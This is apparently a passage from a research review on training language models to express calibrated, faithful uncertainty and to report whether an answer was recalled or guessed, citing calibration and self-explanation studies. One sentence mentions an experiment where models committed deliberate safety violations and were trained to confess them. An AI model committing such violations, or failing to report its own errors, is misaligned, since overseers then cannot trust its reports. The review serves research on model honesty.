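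Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with up to ten paragraphs of text, sometimes removing paragraphs needed to answer them. On new questions of this kind, the expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was almost the same. On six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the original model's 0.40 and the 0.46 after ordinary training, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

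This method trains a model only in how confident to be. If 80% of towns have no station, answering "no" with 80% confidence earns the same average reward whether the model is guessing from the category or has a faint memory of the council's page, so the reward does not encourage it to say which.

The same is true of related methods. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a Brier score on the probabilities of its possible confidence words, so that an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right gets "67%". According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), most reinforcement learning methods of this type add a similar score to the reward and differ mainly in where they apply it and what target they use. They also learn only from confidence values the model already produces, so a model that hardly ever outputs "40%" presumably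 gets little training in using it.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) replaces the number with a marker that the model writes in its reasoning when it is unsure. The model sometimes writes the marker before a right answer or omits it before a wrong one. A guess based on a strong category prior seems especially likely to go unmarked, because no other answer would come close in the model's reasoning.

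### Matching words to repeated answers

Other methods are meant to make a model's hedges *faithful*, which means that they match how likely the model is to give the same answer again, whether or not that answer is true. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedges are a poor guide to their accuracy by default. People also differ in how much doubt they think a given phrase expresses.

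*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a simple method. The researchers sample several answers to a question, measure how often the answers agree, and add a phrase to the answer that reflects the level of agreement, such as "unlikely". They then fine-tune the model on the results. This training is meant to change the model's wording but not its answers.

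Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning instead. The model gives a confidence for every sentence, and the reward is higher if these numbers match how consistent its answers are. The model also predicts how well its own numbers match. Among the replies with above-average faithfulness, training gives more weight to those where this prediction was accurate:

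*Z* = 1 − (*F*_pred − *F*_gold)²

*F*_gold is the share of sentences whose stated confidence was close to the measured confidence, and *F*_pred is the model's own estimate of that share. A second model then turns the numbers into ordinary hedges.

In tests on ten question sets, training on 2,000 questions from PopQA raised the faithfulness score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84 and that of Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is perfectly faithful. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to make their hedges more faithful.

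The extra weighting mattered most for transfer. Without it, Qwen3-8B scored 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on one of the other sets, and its average was slightly lower than before training. The earlier fine-tuning method also transferred less well and lowered Qwen's accuracy from 55% to 38% in this comparison.

These results are strong for small models, but they also concern the level of confidence. A strong category prior makes a model repeat the same guess, so better faithfulness can even make the model sound more confident.

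Yona and colleagues, who argue for faithful hedges, acknowledge that one number is not enough to describe a model's uncertainty. A model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the fact, and these call for different replies, such as "It depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about multi-step AI systems. A low score passed to the next step can show that a result is risky, but often not why or what to do about it. For example, a category-based guess about a town should be checked against a map, but a map would not help with an ambiguous question.

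They also warn that a model may learn to hedge as a style, for example whenever a question mentions a rare entity. The labelling test guards against this by including facts the model has learned about the same obscure towns.

### Reporting how an answer was reached

When a model labels an answer as a guess, it briefly explains what the answer is based on. Several groups have tried to train models to explain themselves accurately, and this work comes closest to teaching them to state the basis of a claim.

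*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to identify the word that most influenced their answer. If a model judges "I hate waking up early" to be negative because of "hate", the researchers train it to name that word or to repeat the sentence with the word blacked out. This teaches the model to report a basis for its answer, but the report is too coarse to identify category-based guesses. If the model says that Tornavik is in Sweden, the most influential word is "Tornavik" whether it remembers the town or guesses from the ending *-vik*.

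*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies whether models can learn to describe what happens inside them, and whether a model can explain itself better than other models can explain it. Such a description could in principle show whether an answer about Tornavik came from a memory of Tornavik or from a pattern in Swedish names.

This may not be easy. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models struggled to mention factors in their explanations even when they had correctly identified those factors as influential. Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Joglekar and colleagues, in which models learned to confess deliberate safety violations but did not carry this over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues think the models couldn't report these errors because nothing inside them marked the answers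 as false.

That explanation may not apply to labelled guesses. To label a guess, a model needs to detect only whether it has used anything it learned about Tornavik, not whether Tornavik has a station. Ferrando and colleagues found features for familiar names, which carry some of this information, but only about the entity and not the particular fact.

The training labels would also go out of date, because the right explanation depends on the model and training changes the model. If the model learns a fact that was labeled "guess", the label becomes false, and training on it would teach the model to label a recalled fact as a guess. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* therefore gets its training signal from experiments on the model itself, changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. For towns, matched control names could provide this signal,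 but they would require several extra runs per example and would still mislabel recalled facts that happen to be typical.

But developers may not need to keep renewing the labels. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained models on fixed explanations of their behaviour, while the behaviour drifted during training. The models' explanations ended up fitting their new behaviour better than the explanations they had trained on. If this also held for labelled guesses, a model might stop labelling an answer as a guess once it had learned the fact, even though its training examples still called that answer a guess.
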